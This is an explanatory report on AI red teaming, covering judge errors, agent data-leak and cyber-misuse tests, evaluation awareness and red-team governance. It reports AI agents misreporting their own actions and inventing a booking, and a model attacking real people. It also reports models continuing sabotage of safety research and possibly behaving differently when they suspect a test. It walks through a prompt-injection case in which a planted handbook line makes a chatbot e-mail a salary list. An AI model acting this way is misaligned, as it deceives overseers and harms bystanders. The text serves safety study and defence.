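A judge can also make one model look safer than another when there is no difference. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that both give harmful answers half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. The judge still labels 60% of the first model's answers harmful, but only 46% of the second's. This would happen if it caught 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flagged 30% of its harmless ones, but caught 76% and wrongly flagged 16% for the second. Researchers have seen this problem with Claude 2.1, which had a harmless way of responding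 that two judges often mistook for a harmful one. A developer should therefore check the judge separately for each model it compares.

People usually check a judge by labelling a sample themselves and seeing how often the judge agrees with them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, did this with an automated monitor that looks for models cheating in tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used cases that staff had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. The institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

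A red-team result can mislead even when the judge scores responses correctly, because some of the requests may not break the policy they are meant to test. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused were meant to break AI companies' usage policies, yet one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers thought only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were acceptable. The study that introduced the requests had reported that jailbreaks succeeded over 80% of the time in this category on two OpenAI models, and presented this as evidence that they still got past the company's ban. Many of those successes may have been models answering reasonable questions.

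### The Korean and Singaporean test of agents

In June 2026 the AI safety institutes of South Korea and Singapore reported on a joint test of whether AI agents leak data during ordinary work (Baek, Noh and colleagues, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). The institutes gave three agents 12 tasks, such as processing refunds and sending handover files to new employees. The agents could use e-mail, databases and other tools that held more sensitive information than the tasks required. Nobody attacked the agents, so this was not red teaming in the strict sense. One task came close, because a simulated customer kept pressing for supplier details that the agent was not allowed to reveal.

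Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times with each agent, for 720 runs in all. A fourth model acted as both the user and the judge. For each task it answered 5 to 15 specific questions, some about whether the agent had done the job correctly and some about whether it had handled data safely. The researchers kept the questions factual. "Did an e-mail contain an API key?" leaves a judge less room for interpretation than "Did an e-mail contain anything sensitive?"

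The table shows the share of runs in which an agent met every correctness and safety criterion. The researchers did not name the models.

| Agent | Singaporean tasks, run in Singapore | Singaporean tasks, run in South Korea | Korean tasks, run in Singapore | Korean tasks, run in South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
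| Model C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

These numbers look bad partly because the measure is strict. The agents met between 80% and 100% of the individual safety criteria, depending on the model and the set of tasks, but missing even one meant the whole run counted as a safety failure. Agents could also do all the work correctly and still break at least one safety rule. Two of them did so every time Singapore ran the task with the insistent customer.

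Model B's results on the Singaporean tasks show how much the test environment matters. It got full marks in 58% of runs in Singapore and 35% in South Korea, although the institutes had agreed on the tasks and criteria. Its safety scores were almost identical in the two countries, so the gap came from how well it did the work. Someone who saw only the first figure would judge the model quite differently from someone who saw only the second, though some of the gap may be chance because each figure is based on only 60 runs.

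An agent that fails early can look safe because it never reaches the step where it could do harm, such as sending an e-mail that leaks a secret. When an agent failed too early to be tested on a safety criterion, the institutes marked that criterion "not applicable", left it out of the safety score and reported how often this happened. In South Korea's runs of its own tasks, 19% of Model C's safety criteria were not applicable. Ordinary red-team reports would benefit from the same practice, since an attack that fails because the chatbot crashed is poor evidence that the chatbot's defences work.

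People then reviewed about a tenth of the runs. They agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in South Korea's. Most disagreements were about interpretation. In one case, an agent had to summarise a list of software problems without revealing the secrets in them. It read only the titles, so it never saw the secrets. The judge model credited this as a protective measure. The human reviewer correctly marked the criterion as not applicable, because the agent had never faced the risk.

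The reviewers also found agents that misreported their own behaviour. One told a customer about the internal risk flags on the customer's account, then wrote in its summary that it had not revealed them. A judge who relied on that summary would have passed the agent.

### Scale AI's test of cyber misuse

In November 2026 Scale AI, an American company, published the results of a test of whether models help people attack computer systems. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and governments, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models differ and that testing finds problems. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) also explains the company's scoring in useful detail.

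Graders first score what the user asked for, without looking at the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then ask how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. Working code brings the user closer than an explanation of an attack does, because the user then only has to find a target, rather than write the code as well. If an attacker splits a job into harmless-looking pieces, the graders score the whole conversation.

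The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. A working tool that scans for weaknesses is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a victim. Rating findings this way makes more sense than counting every success equally, since one critical finding may matter more than fifty medium ones.

Scale also counts wrongful refusals as failures, because most people who ask a model about computer security are defenders, developers or students. The testers write four prompts on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Without this check, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

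Scale ran the published test in September, sending six models 1,849 human-written prompts that covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A judge model recorded a violation when an answer was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst result came from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, with violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

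With so many prompts, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference between 44% and 16%. The percentages are weaker evidence of how often real attackers would succeed, because Scale's staff chose the mix of prompts. Each prompt was a single message with no follow-up, so testers could not adapt to a refusal. This makes the test closer to a benchmark than to a full red-teaming exercise. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run programs, since attackers use them that way. An attacker may need only one usable answer, and even a model with a rate under 1% may have given usable answers to as many as 18 prompts.

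### From a clean report to a release

Suppose a red team reports finding little, and a manager concludes that the system is safe to release. This conclusion assumes that the team covered the attacks that matter, the testers had enough skill and time, the test was realistic, and the system has not changed since. If any of these assumptions is false, the system may be unsafe even if the report is accurate.

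*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines six early exercises, five on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and one at DEF CON. Telling testers to find anything harmful did not always lead to a broad search. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and left harder attacks untested.

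Language is a common gap in red-team testing. In 2026 Singapore invited people from 14 countries in Asia and the Pacific to test AI applications for data leaks in English and regional languages. The organisers found inadequate protection across languages, according to a summary published alongside Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A team that tested such an application only in English might have correctly reported that it found little. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing is still in English and that most AI experts overlook attacks by insiders.

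A test's starting point also affects what it can find. UK AISI found no case of the models it tested starting to sabotage safety research unprompted. But when it tested whether they would continue sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did.

The teams that Feffer and colleagues studied ranged from invited specialists to members of the public hired online. The specialists usually had fewer limits on time and sometimes worked with versions of the model without safeguards. The public testers had limited time and access, so their failure to find a complicated attack is very weak evidence that none exists.

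Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes how the pace of development and the cost of computing are making it harder for even specialists to evaluate frontier models. Attackers, meanwhile, are gaining better tools. Oathout and colleagues cite British tests in which AI models completed 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. A tester who matched a typical attacker in the spring may no longer do so in the autumn if the attacker has a newer model.

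A red-team result applies only to the version of the system that the team attacked, which is why the Japanese guide calls for new tests after important changes.

Retesting a model after a change works when somebody decides to make the change and can order a new test. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that safety tests assume developers freeze a model's weights before testing it and release it in that state. A model that kept learning from its users would gradually move away from the version that passed the test, without anyone deciding to change it.

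### When the model suspects a test

The realism of a test used to depend mainly on its environment, such as whether the copy of a system behaved like the live one. Now a capable model may also notice that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models acting as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage the work, and whether they could tell a test from real use.

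By December 2026, UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in alignment evaluations, which check whether a model reliably follows the goals it should. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure does not show that the model believed it was being tested, or that it behaved differently as a result. But developers can no longer simply assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use.

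If the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only 12 of 300 clean runs would be evidence about real use. Twelve clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22%, compared with 1% for the full 300. (The earlier 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few runs.) This is the worst case. If suspicion doesn't change the model's behaviour, all 300 runs count as evidence.

Where a model falls between these extremes depends on how much suspicion changes what it does. Anthropic has published some evidence on this, which cheema (2026) examined in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The company used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model scored whether awareness of a test had shaped what Mythos 5.2 did. This awareness had affected a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post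 criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether these choices became better or worse, or by how much. That criticism seems fair, because readers need to know the direction and size of the effect to interpret a clean result.

A model may behave better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could appear harmless until release, and that more capable models will probably be better at hiding their awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

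Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. During a British hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

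A failure in a red-team test still counts against a system, but good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. This is probably less of a problem when a person types attacks into a chatbot, since real attackers send strange prompts too. It is more of a problem when testers give an agent ordinary work and watch for misconduct, because the result depends on the agent believing the work is real.

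Making a test environment more realistic can make agents less likely to suspect a test, but some still do. Baek and colleagues used common workplace software, plausible data and realistic dates, and their agents rarely mentioned a simulation except in the flight-booking task. When the booking site would not open, one agent decided that it was in a test, invented a reservation and added the flights to the calendar.

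### The charge of security theatre

In 2024, when governments had just begun to write red teaming into policy, Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting it as a cure for every AI risk came close to "security theater". Security theater makes people feel safer without doing much to protect them. The researchers accepted that companies might use red teaming effectively in private, but they objected that the term was so vague it could reassure regulators without committing a developer to any particular test.

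In the six cases, the teams had different goals, methods and resources, and there was no standard way to report results. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published in only three cases, one of which included a dataset of 38,961 attacks that other developers could use to test their own models. In the other three, outsiders had to rely on the developers' account of what the testers had found.

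Majumdar and colleagues agreed in 2025 that the field lacked common standards. Their wider version of red teaming covers every stage of a project, though they treat it as a small part of a larger set of safety tools. This addresses the complaint that the practice is too narrow. It does less to address the complaint that the term is vague, because claims of red teaming are even harder to check when the term covers every stage.

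Chouldechova and colleagues criticise how people compare red-teaming numbers, not red teaming that only looks for examples of failure. If a tester gets the chatbot to reveal a salary file, the company has found a real failure, however vaguely it defines red teaming. The researchers recommend that developers who want to compare rates state exactly what the rate measures, check that the test prompts are really harmful, and report the judge's errors for each system.

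Red-teaming practice has also become better defined since 2024, at least in written guidance. Scale and the Japanese institute both want testers to define failure before they start, which makes a result easier to check. The criticism that red teaming is theatre still applies to a company that cites a clean report as proof of safety, but it applies much less to one that finds a flaw, fixes it and runs the attack again.

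Feffer and colleagues also list questions for anyone planning a red-team exercise or reading its results. Many concern the points above, such as which version the team tested, how much time it had and whether its resources matched those of a real attacker. The last few are about the people who receive the results, including who is in charge of fixing the problems found and how the organisation will hold them to account.

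## Who decides, who checks and who can stop a release

A red-team report is useful only if somebody reads it, pays for repairs and, if the problem is bad enough, holds back the product. Official guidance is for organisations to assign these jobs before testing starts. A manager who first hears of a flaw a few days before a launch has a strong incentive to call it minor.

Much of this advice comes from four texts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 as voluntary guidance, together with a playbook of suggested actions. ISO/IEC 42001, from the same year, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. Adoption is voluntary, but an organisation that wants a certificate has to satisfy an outside auditor. Japan's *AI Guidelines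 for Business*, issued by two ministries, describe what the government expects of companies and carry no penalties.

The newest of the four is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The Chinese standards body released it on 14 September 2026 after drafting it under the guidance of the national internet regulator, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is also guidance, but regulators may use it to judge companies. In a state television interview published in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, called it a ruler for measuring companies.

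### Authority and money

NIST wants an organisation's executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority, and to review the whole management system at planned intervals. The Japanese ministries likewise expect senior managers to lead. TC260 wants separate safety duties for model developers, service providers and users.

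Dividing duties between companies does not determine who is responsible inside each one. Naming one executive settles this, provided the executive can spend money and change the launch date.

ISO/IEC has the firmest wording on budgets, requiring an organisation to work out what resources its management system needs and provide them, but it sets no amount. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists finding money and people as the second of its 15 steps. Neither provision protects a red team if the manager of the product it attacks controls its budget. If that manager pays for ten days of testing and the testers find something alarming on the ninth, they have to ask the same manager for more time.

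NIST goes furthest on the power to stop development or deployment. It recommends that someone decide, on the evidence, whether either should proceed. If the risks are unacceptable, it says work should stop safely until the organisation can manage them. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI also suggests preparing a plan for halting a system. But NIST leaves each organisation to choose who can order a halt, and that choice largely determines whether one is ever ordered.

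The ISO/IEC standard covers release in one of its controls, which are listed measures that a certified organisation must consider but may omit if it justifies the omission in writing. Under this control, the organisation plans the deployment and checks before release that the system meets the organisation's own requirements. A company with weak release requirements could therefore meet the standard and still release a chatbot that leaks data.

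### Independent checks

NIST recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. An employee can therefore be independent enough, as long as they are not testing their own work. NIST's supplement applies the same rule to people who run structured tests of generative models.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires impartial internal auditors, and the Japanese ministries expect companies to have their AI management evaluated by experts who neither designed nor run it. Both kinds of review examine the management system, so they would reveal that nobody had answered a red team's report. Neither provision requires anyone to attack the AI system itself, so an organisation could obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without ever hiring a red team.

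Li Yangchun, of an institute that helped to write China's AI safety governance framework, told state television that the framework combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports this account and a warning from Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's technical centre, that regular professional testing of safeguards is still missing and urgently needed. China is therefore still building the system of outside checks that Li describes.

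Independence also depends on whom the testers answer to. The US Navy team that the Defense Science Board praised reported to an official outside the submarine programme. An AI company could copy this by having its red team report to the head of risk. Moving the team to a separate office would make it little more independent if the head of product still decided its members' pay and promotion.

### What should happen to a finding

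An escalation route is a list of people to tell, in order, with a time limit for each. NIST asks for clear, documented lines of communication about AI risk. The Japan AI Safety Institute says the red team should confirm the route before the first attack. 央广网 reports that the Chinese framework calls for internal management rules and emergency procedures so that companies can discover, locate and deal with problems.

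Someone must then be responsible for each repair. The Japanese institute assigns the improvement plan to the system's manager. NIST asks organisations to plan and document how they will respond to each high-priority risk, whether by reducing it, avoiding it, passing it to someone else or accepting it. Under ISO/IEC 42001, designated managers must approve the plan for treating risks and accept whatever risk remains. This rule is useful because it makes an identifiable manager responsible even for a decision not to act.

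The ISO/IEC standard also requires organisations to review whether a corrective action worked and to record the problem and the result. Like the Japanese guide, it does not require them to repeat the attack during the review.

Staff who raise concerns may need protection from their own managers. ISO/IEC's list of controls includes a process for reporting concerns about an organisation's AI work, and the guidance for it covers confidentiality and reprisals. NIST's playbook suggests protections for whistleblowers who report serious problems. These measures matter most when the escalation route fails, for instance because the person at the top has told the testers to keep quiet.

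The table shows where the clearest request for each component comes from.

| Component | Clearest request | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Senior responsibility | ISO/IEC 42001: top management assigns roles and reviews the system | Required for a certificate |
| Independent red team | NIST: assessors who did not build the system | Voluntary |
| Budget | ISO/IEC 42001: the organisation provides the resources needed | Required for a certificate; no minimum |
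| Escalation route | Japan AI Safety Institute: agreed before the attacks | Voluntary |
| Owner for each fix | Japan AI Safety Institute: the system's manager | Voluntary |
| Retesting | ISO/IEC 42001: review of whether a correction worked | Required for a certificate; a repeat attack is optional |
| Records | ISO/IEC 42001: documented problems, actions and results | Required for a certificate |
| Protection for staff | ISO/IEC 42001: a process for reporting concerns | A control that an organisation may omit with reasons |
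| Authority to delay | NIST: a decision on whether to proceed, and a stop if risk is unacceptable | Voluntary |

The documents with the strictest wording tend to give the least detail about red teaming. ISO/IEC can require almost any organisation to keep records because its requirement is so general. The Japanese institute's advice is voluntary, so the institute can describe details such as who phones whom during an attack.

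TC260 ties the amount of control to risk, which it grades by where a system is used, how capable it is and how many people it reaches. This seems sensible for small companies, because a five-person firm with a chatbot for restaurant bookings can't staff nine separate functions and probably doesn't need to.

### The three lines model

Many banks and other large companies organise risk management in three lines, which NIST's playbook mentions as one way to encourage people to challenge decisions about AI. The first line is the product team, which is responsible for the risks its product creates. The second is a separate risk function, which sets the rules and challenges the team's judgements. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board or one of its committees.

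The product team comes first because it can change the product. If the risk function owned every risk, engineers could build whatever they liked and leave others to object. The risk function needs enough technical knowledge to tell when an engineer's reassurance is wrong. Auditors stay out of day-to-day decisions so that they never have to judge their own work.

A red team inside the product team hears about new features early and can test them with little effort, but it works for the people whose launch it might delay. A red team inside the risk function has more freedom but may learn about changes late. A large developer could have both, with product engineers attacking each new feature and a separate team attacking the finished system. Putting the main red team in internal audit would be awkward, because the auditors would then have to check how well their own colleagues had tested.

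The separation can also weaken without anyone deciding to end it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk (2026)* applies three safety engineering methods to a coding agent at an imaginary frontier developer, based on public documents. It concludes that ordinary variation in daily work can gradually make safeguards less independent and less well calibrated. For example, a risk officer might join the product team's morning meetings to save time, and after six months share the team's view of which problems are normal. The scenario is a reconstruction, so it shows how this could happen but gives no evidence of how often it does.

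### A serious finding one week before launch

Suppose the company with the document chatbot now lets it send e-mail. On a Monday, seven days before launch, a tester plants a line in the staff handbook and asks about parental leave. The chatbot answers the question and also e-mails a salary list to an outside address. The attack works in 12 of 40 attempts.

The tester phones the contact on the escalation list, who works in the risk function, without waiting to write a report. She saves the prompts, the answers and the version number of the system. By the evening, the product manager and the head of security know what she found.

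On Tuesday the product manager becomes the owner of the fix and proposes a medium rating, saying that only about 30 people can edit the handbook. The risk officer asks for the list of people with editing rights, which has 140 names, including contractors who left in the spring. She rates the finding as high. If she had accepted the figure of 30 without checking it, her signature on the form would not have been a second check on the rating.

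The engineers spend Wednesday writing a filter that removes instructions from retrieved documents. On Thursday the tester tries 60 more attacks, some reworded to get round the filter, and none succeeds. The product manager wants to launch as planned.

Sixty attempts without a leak are weak support for that. By the 3/n rule, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%. The attacker has to plant the line only once, and it can then work whenever a colleague's question retrieves that page. If each retrieval has a 1% chance of leaking the list, the list has about an 87% chance of leaking at least once in 200 retrievals.

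On Friday the executive who controls the release hears from the product manager and the risk officer, with the tester in the room. The executive could delay the launch, launch with the new filter, or launch without e-mail. Removing the e-mail permission stops this leak completely, regardless of how well the filter works. But a planted line could still send readers to a fake login page, so the personnel department also has to reduce the number of editors and have a second person approve each change.

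The executive chooses to launch on Monday without e-mail. The decision record lists the remaining risk, who accepted it and when it will be reviewed. E-mail stays off until the red team has attacked a later version.

Three months later, internal auditors pick this finding from the log. They confirm that e-mail is still off, but find that the list of editors has grown from 3 people to 11 because managers kept asking for exceptions. They report this to the board's audit committee. The original repair was good, but the exceptions weakened it, and nobody would have noticed without the audit.

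This company was lucky in its timing. If the executive had been unreachable, or if a release committee had met once a month, the chatbot might have launched before anyone used the power to delay it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also identifies this kind of failure, in which delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise correct action useless. A company should therefore measure how long its escalation takes, perhaps by rehearsing it, and name a deputy who can make the decision.

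### The Japanese guide's division of roles

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide gives the tested system's own manager more authority than a strict three lines model would. The institute wants the attackers to be independent of the people who build and run the system, but the manager writes the final report. Once executives approve the improvement plan, the company dissolves the red team, and the manager oversees the repairs and follow-up.

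This arrangement partly reflects the guide's intended readers, who are mainly managers who build or provide AI systems and the executives above them. Many of their companies have no permanent red team. The arrangement lets such a company assemble a team for a few weeks, perhaps from an outside firm, and then send everyone back to their usual work.

The manager also knows things that the testers do not. A tester can show that the chatbot reveals a supplier's prices, but may not know whether those prices are already public or whether the leak would end a contract worth half the company's sales. Without this knowledge, a tester could easily rate the risk too high or too low.

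Writing the assessment also gives the manager ownership of the repairs. The manager has to find engineers, move deadlines and explain the cost. If the red team wrote the whole report, the manager could treat the repairs as optional requests from outsiders. A manager who wrote the assessment would also find it harder to claim later that nobody explained the problem.

However, the manager has a conflict of interest. A high rating may delay the manager's launch and suggest that their team did poor work. The attackers report their results separately, which offers some protection, but an executive who reads only the manager's version might read that a leak has "limited business impact" and never learn that the attack worked on the first attempt.

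When a company dissolves the team, the people who understand the attack leave before the repairs are finished. Somebody else can use their logs to resend the same prompts, but a filter that blocks only those exact words would pass this retest. The original tester would try a reworded version within minutes. The company also loses what the testers learned from attacks that nearly worked, because reports rarely include it.

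Organisations may benefit from changing their testers from time to time. One interviewee in *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) said that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for flaws suggested by the training and become less creative. A new team would bring new ideas to the next exercise, but it would be a poor choice for checking the last exercise's repairs, because that job depends on remembering the old attack.

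The manager should probably keep assessing business impact but not have the final say on how serious a finding is. Executives could routinely receive the results report, with a short note from the attackers wherever they disagree with the manager's rating. The company could also keep one tester under contract until the retest. Both changes cost little and leave the repairs with the person best placed to organise them.

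### What red teamers say about their organisations

*Organization Matters* also describes what happens when the people who run a test do not want to hear its results. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or did closely related work. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions and the other 15, which averaged 46 minutes, for the formal study. Of those 15 people, six worked inside technology companies, five did research at universities, and four worked for outside testing firms or on government projects. Two coders looked for themes in the transcripts, and the team grouped 266 codes into 31 categories.

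Most of the testing happened late. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began after the software had been built, and four described tests just before release. By then, flaws in the basic design were expensive to fix, and colleagues treated the people who found them as a threat to the schedule.

An outside tester recalled that on the fifth day of one exercise, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another team attacked weather-prediction software, reached a back door and paused the sensors connected to the AI. The leaders at first liked the team's fake disaster reports and thought they might attract people on social media, but later angrily ordered the team to stop. The defenders could not repair the flaw, which lay in the system's architecture.

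Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance. Such resistance is a good reason to have an escalation route that does not end with the person who wants the product released. A bigger budget or a better report format would not have helped either team much, because the people in charge already understood the findings.

Other organisations accepted testing but kept it narrow. One interviewee checked a social-media bot against a list of banned words, which four colleagues had divided among themselves, and their discussions did not go beyond the list. An expert on a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to test whether it would repeat them. An engineer at an online shop said her company did not want to be the worst in the industry on AI safety, but would aim to be "the second least" compliant.

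Such tests produce tidy records, and an auditor could confirm that the staff had checked every word. An organisation can therefore have every component of internal governance in place while its red team misses the harms that matter to users. Someone with authority also has to ask whether the scope of the tests makes sense.

The red teams were often small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who finds a serious flaw will have a hard time telling a senior engineer that the launch has to wait. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to staff who looked at disturbing material all day. At one company, managers gradually moved testing for AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

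These accounts are vivid but have clear limits. The researchers found interviewees through social networks and asked them to recommend others, so the group may share employers, friends or complaints. More than half of those in the formal study had under a year of experience, and only two were women. All worked in China, where rules about banned content shape much of the testing. The researchers did not compare what interviewees told them with company records or the views of the managers concerned.

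Some of the work was only loosely red teaming. One interviewee tested how a virtual try-on app coped with heavy traffic and weak connections, which is ordinary performance testing. The study is good evidence that testers face pressure in recognisable forms. Its counts, such as 11 out of 15, cover only the interviewees, so they do not show what share of companies put pressure on testers.

### Whether the findings get fixed

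Ren and colleagues mostly report obstacles to fixing flaws, and their interviews cannot provide a repair rate. Calculating one would require a list of findings from each exercise, the date of every repair and the result of a new attack on the repaired system. Even then, the percentage could mislead, because a company that fixed 19 trivial flaws but not one that leaks salary data would have a repair rate of 95%.

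Earlier research on AI ethics staff is consistent with the interviews. Ren and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ali and colleagues, which found that these staff struggled to prioritise ethics under pressure to launch products, and that reorganisations broke up their working relationships and disrupted institutional memory. Ethics staff are not red teamers, but a red-team finding can similarly be lost when the person responsible for it changes jobs. If the log names only "Kenji in product", the repair may stop when Kenji moves to sales. It is safer to record both the person and the post, and to require a handover when someone leaves that post.

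*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* concludes that published safety frameworks can leave outsiders unable to verify responsibilities and feedback loops. For example, a company may write that its safety committee reviews serious findings, but readers still won't know whether the committee has ever delayed a launch.

A developer could answer part of this without revealing how any attack works. It could publish the number of serious findings still open at release, the median time to repair the others, and how many repairs held when the red team attacked again. It could also report how often somebody used the power to delay a release. If nobody did, every product might have been ready on time, or people might have been afraid to object, so readers would need to compare that figure with the number of serious findings left open.

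## How governments and research institutes write the guidance together

Under official guidance, developers should record who made each decision about a risk, and why. The bodies that write the guidance vary in how fully they document their own decisions. Japan's communications ministry has published its reply to each comment on one of its guidelines, whereas ISO shares its working drafts only within its committees.

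A cabinet, parliament or ministry usually commissions and funds a national guidance document. Officials or a public research institute draft it, often with a committee of outside experts, and then invite comments. The body in charge revises the text and issues it under its own name.

Whoever writes the first draft has the most influence, because they decide what the document will cover. If someone later asks for a missing subject to be added, the drafters can reply that it is out of scope. A company with an employee on the drafting committee may therefore shape the result more than one that sends in ten pages of comments.

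### A Japanese guideline, from cabinet plan to draft

The Japan AI Safety Institute published the red-teaming guide. The government placed the institute within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, under its 2024 innovation strategy. Several ministries and agencies take part in the institute's work.

In March 2026, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications announced the final version of a guideline on technical measures for AI security (*Results of the public comment solicitation*, 2026). The guideline covers defending language models rather than red teaming them, but it deals with many of the same attacks. It is also the best case for seeing who influenced what, because the ministry has published much of the paperwork behind it.

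In its digital plan of June 2025, the cabinet ordered the ministry to publish a guideline on generative AI and security by the end of March 2026 and to update it the following year. The ministry's budget summary lists the guideline within a package of 2.15 billion yen. That package also covers joint research with American organisations, the collection of threat reports and the protection of infrastructure, so the total gives little indication of what the guideline cost.

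The ministry set up a ten-person committee chaired by Mori Tatsuya of Waseda University. According to the ministry's outline, seven members worked for companies, including NTT, KDDI's research arm, the insurer Tokio Marine, and two firms that build language models, Preferred Networks and SB Intuitions. The other two were a lawyer and a researcher from the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. The Japan AI Safety Institute and several ministries attended as observers.

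The committee planned to meet about once a month from September 2025 but had met six times by 5 December. According to the minutes, the sixth meeting lasted an hour and a half. A researcher from the National Institute of Informatics presented work on safety benchmarks for language models, and the committee also had its own draft report to discuss. It finished the report that month, and on 26 December the ministry published a draft guideline based on it.

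A reader can't tell whether an official, a committee member or a hired consultant drafted a particular passage. The committee's report has the committee's name on its cover, and the final guideline has only the ministry's.

### How an ISO specification is made

A technical specification is a type of document that ISO uses for subjects that are still developing. No single government orders one. Each country takes part through its national standards body, such as BSI in Britain or DIN in Germany, and the process has five main stages:

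1. A national body proposes the project. The other members vote on it, and several of them must offer experts to do the work.
2. ISO registers the project as an approved work item, and a working group writes a draft.
3. The working group sends a committee draft to the national bodies for comment.
4. The national bodies vote on a final draft, called a draft technical specification.
5. ISO publishes the document and sells it.

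Employers, rather than ISO, pay the experts, which favours large companies, government institutes and consultancies that can spare someone for years of meetings. Readers also pay 159 Swiss francs for ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), the general specification on testing AI systems.

The red-teaming specification, 42119-7, is still at the second stage. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, the entry from the Serbian standards body ISS, lists the specification at 20.00, the code for a newly registered project. In August 2026 the German entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, still described it as an approved work item.

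The editor hopes to publish 42119-7 in December 2027, which is possible but leaves little time to resolve a serious disagreement. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2024), the committee on information security, allowed 14 months between committee draft and publication for one of its own specifications. At that pace, 42119-7 would have needed a committee draft by about October 2026. The last steps can go quickly. National bodies voted on the final draft of Part 2 between 9 June and 4 August 2025, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), and ISO published it that November.

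### South Korea edits the red-teaming standard

The editor of 42119-7 is Jeon Jong Hong, a principal researcher at South Korea's government-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, or ETRI. An editor collects the experts' contributions, turns them into a text and proposes how to settle comments. The editor can't overrule the national bodies but handles most of the wording they vote on.

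Jeon also proposed and co-edited Part 2, which took more than five years. The money for that work came from two ETRI projects on testing AI medical devices, within a research programme that the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety supported. ETRI is also developing a red-team method for healthcare with Asan Medical Center, a hospital in Seoul.

The South Korean government has its own reasons to support the project, since a country that edits a standard can make sure its own companies are ready for it. ETRI presents the standards as part of a national strategy for "Sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can build and control without depending on others. Jeon is also a member of the National AI Strategy Committee and has called for more long-term investment in international standards.

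Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness* reports that ETRI has formed a consortium on red-teaming standards with Naver, Upstage, KT, LG AI Research, SelectStar and STA. The first four build language models. STA is a software-testing firm that began as an ETRI start-up, and its technical director, Stuart Reid, co-edited Part 2 with Jeon.

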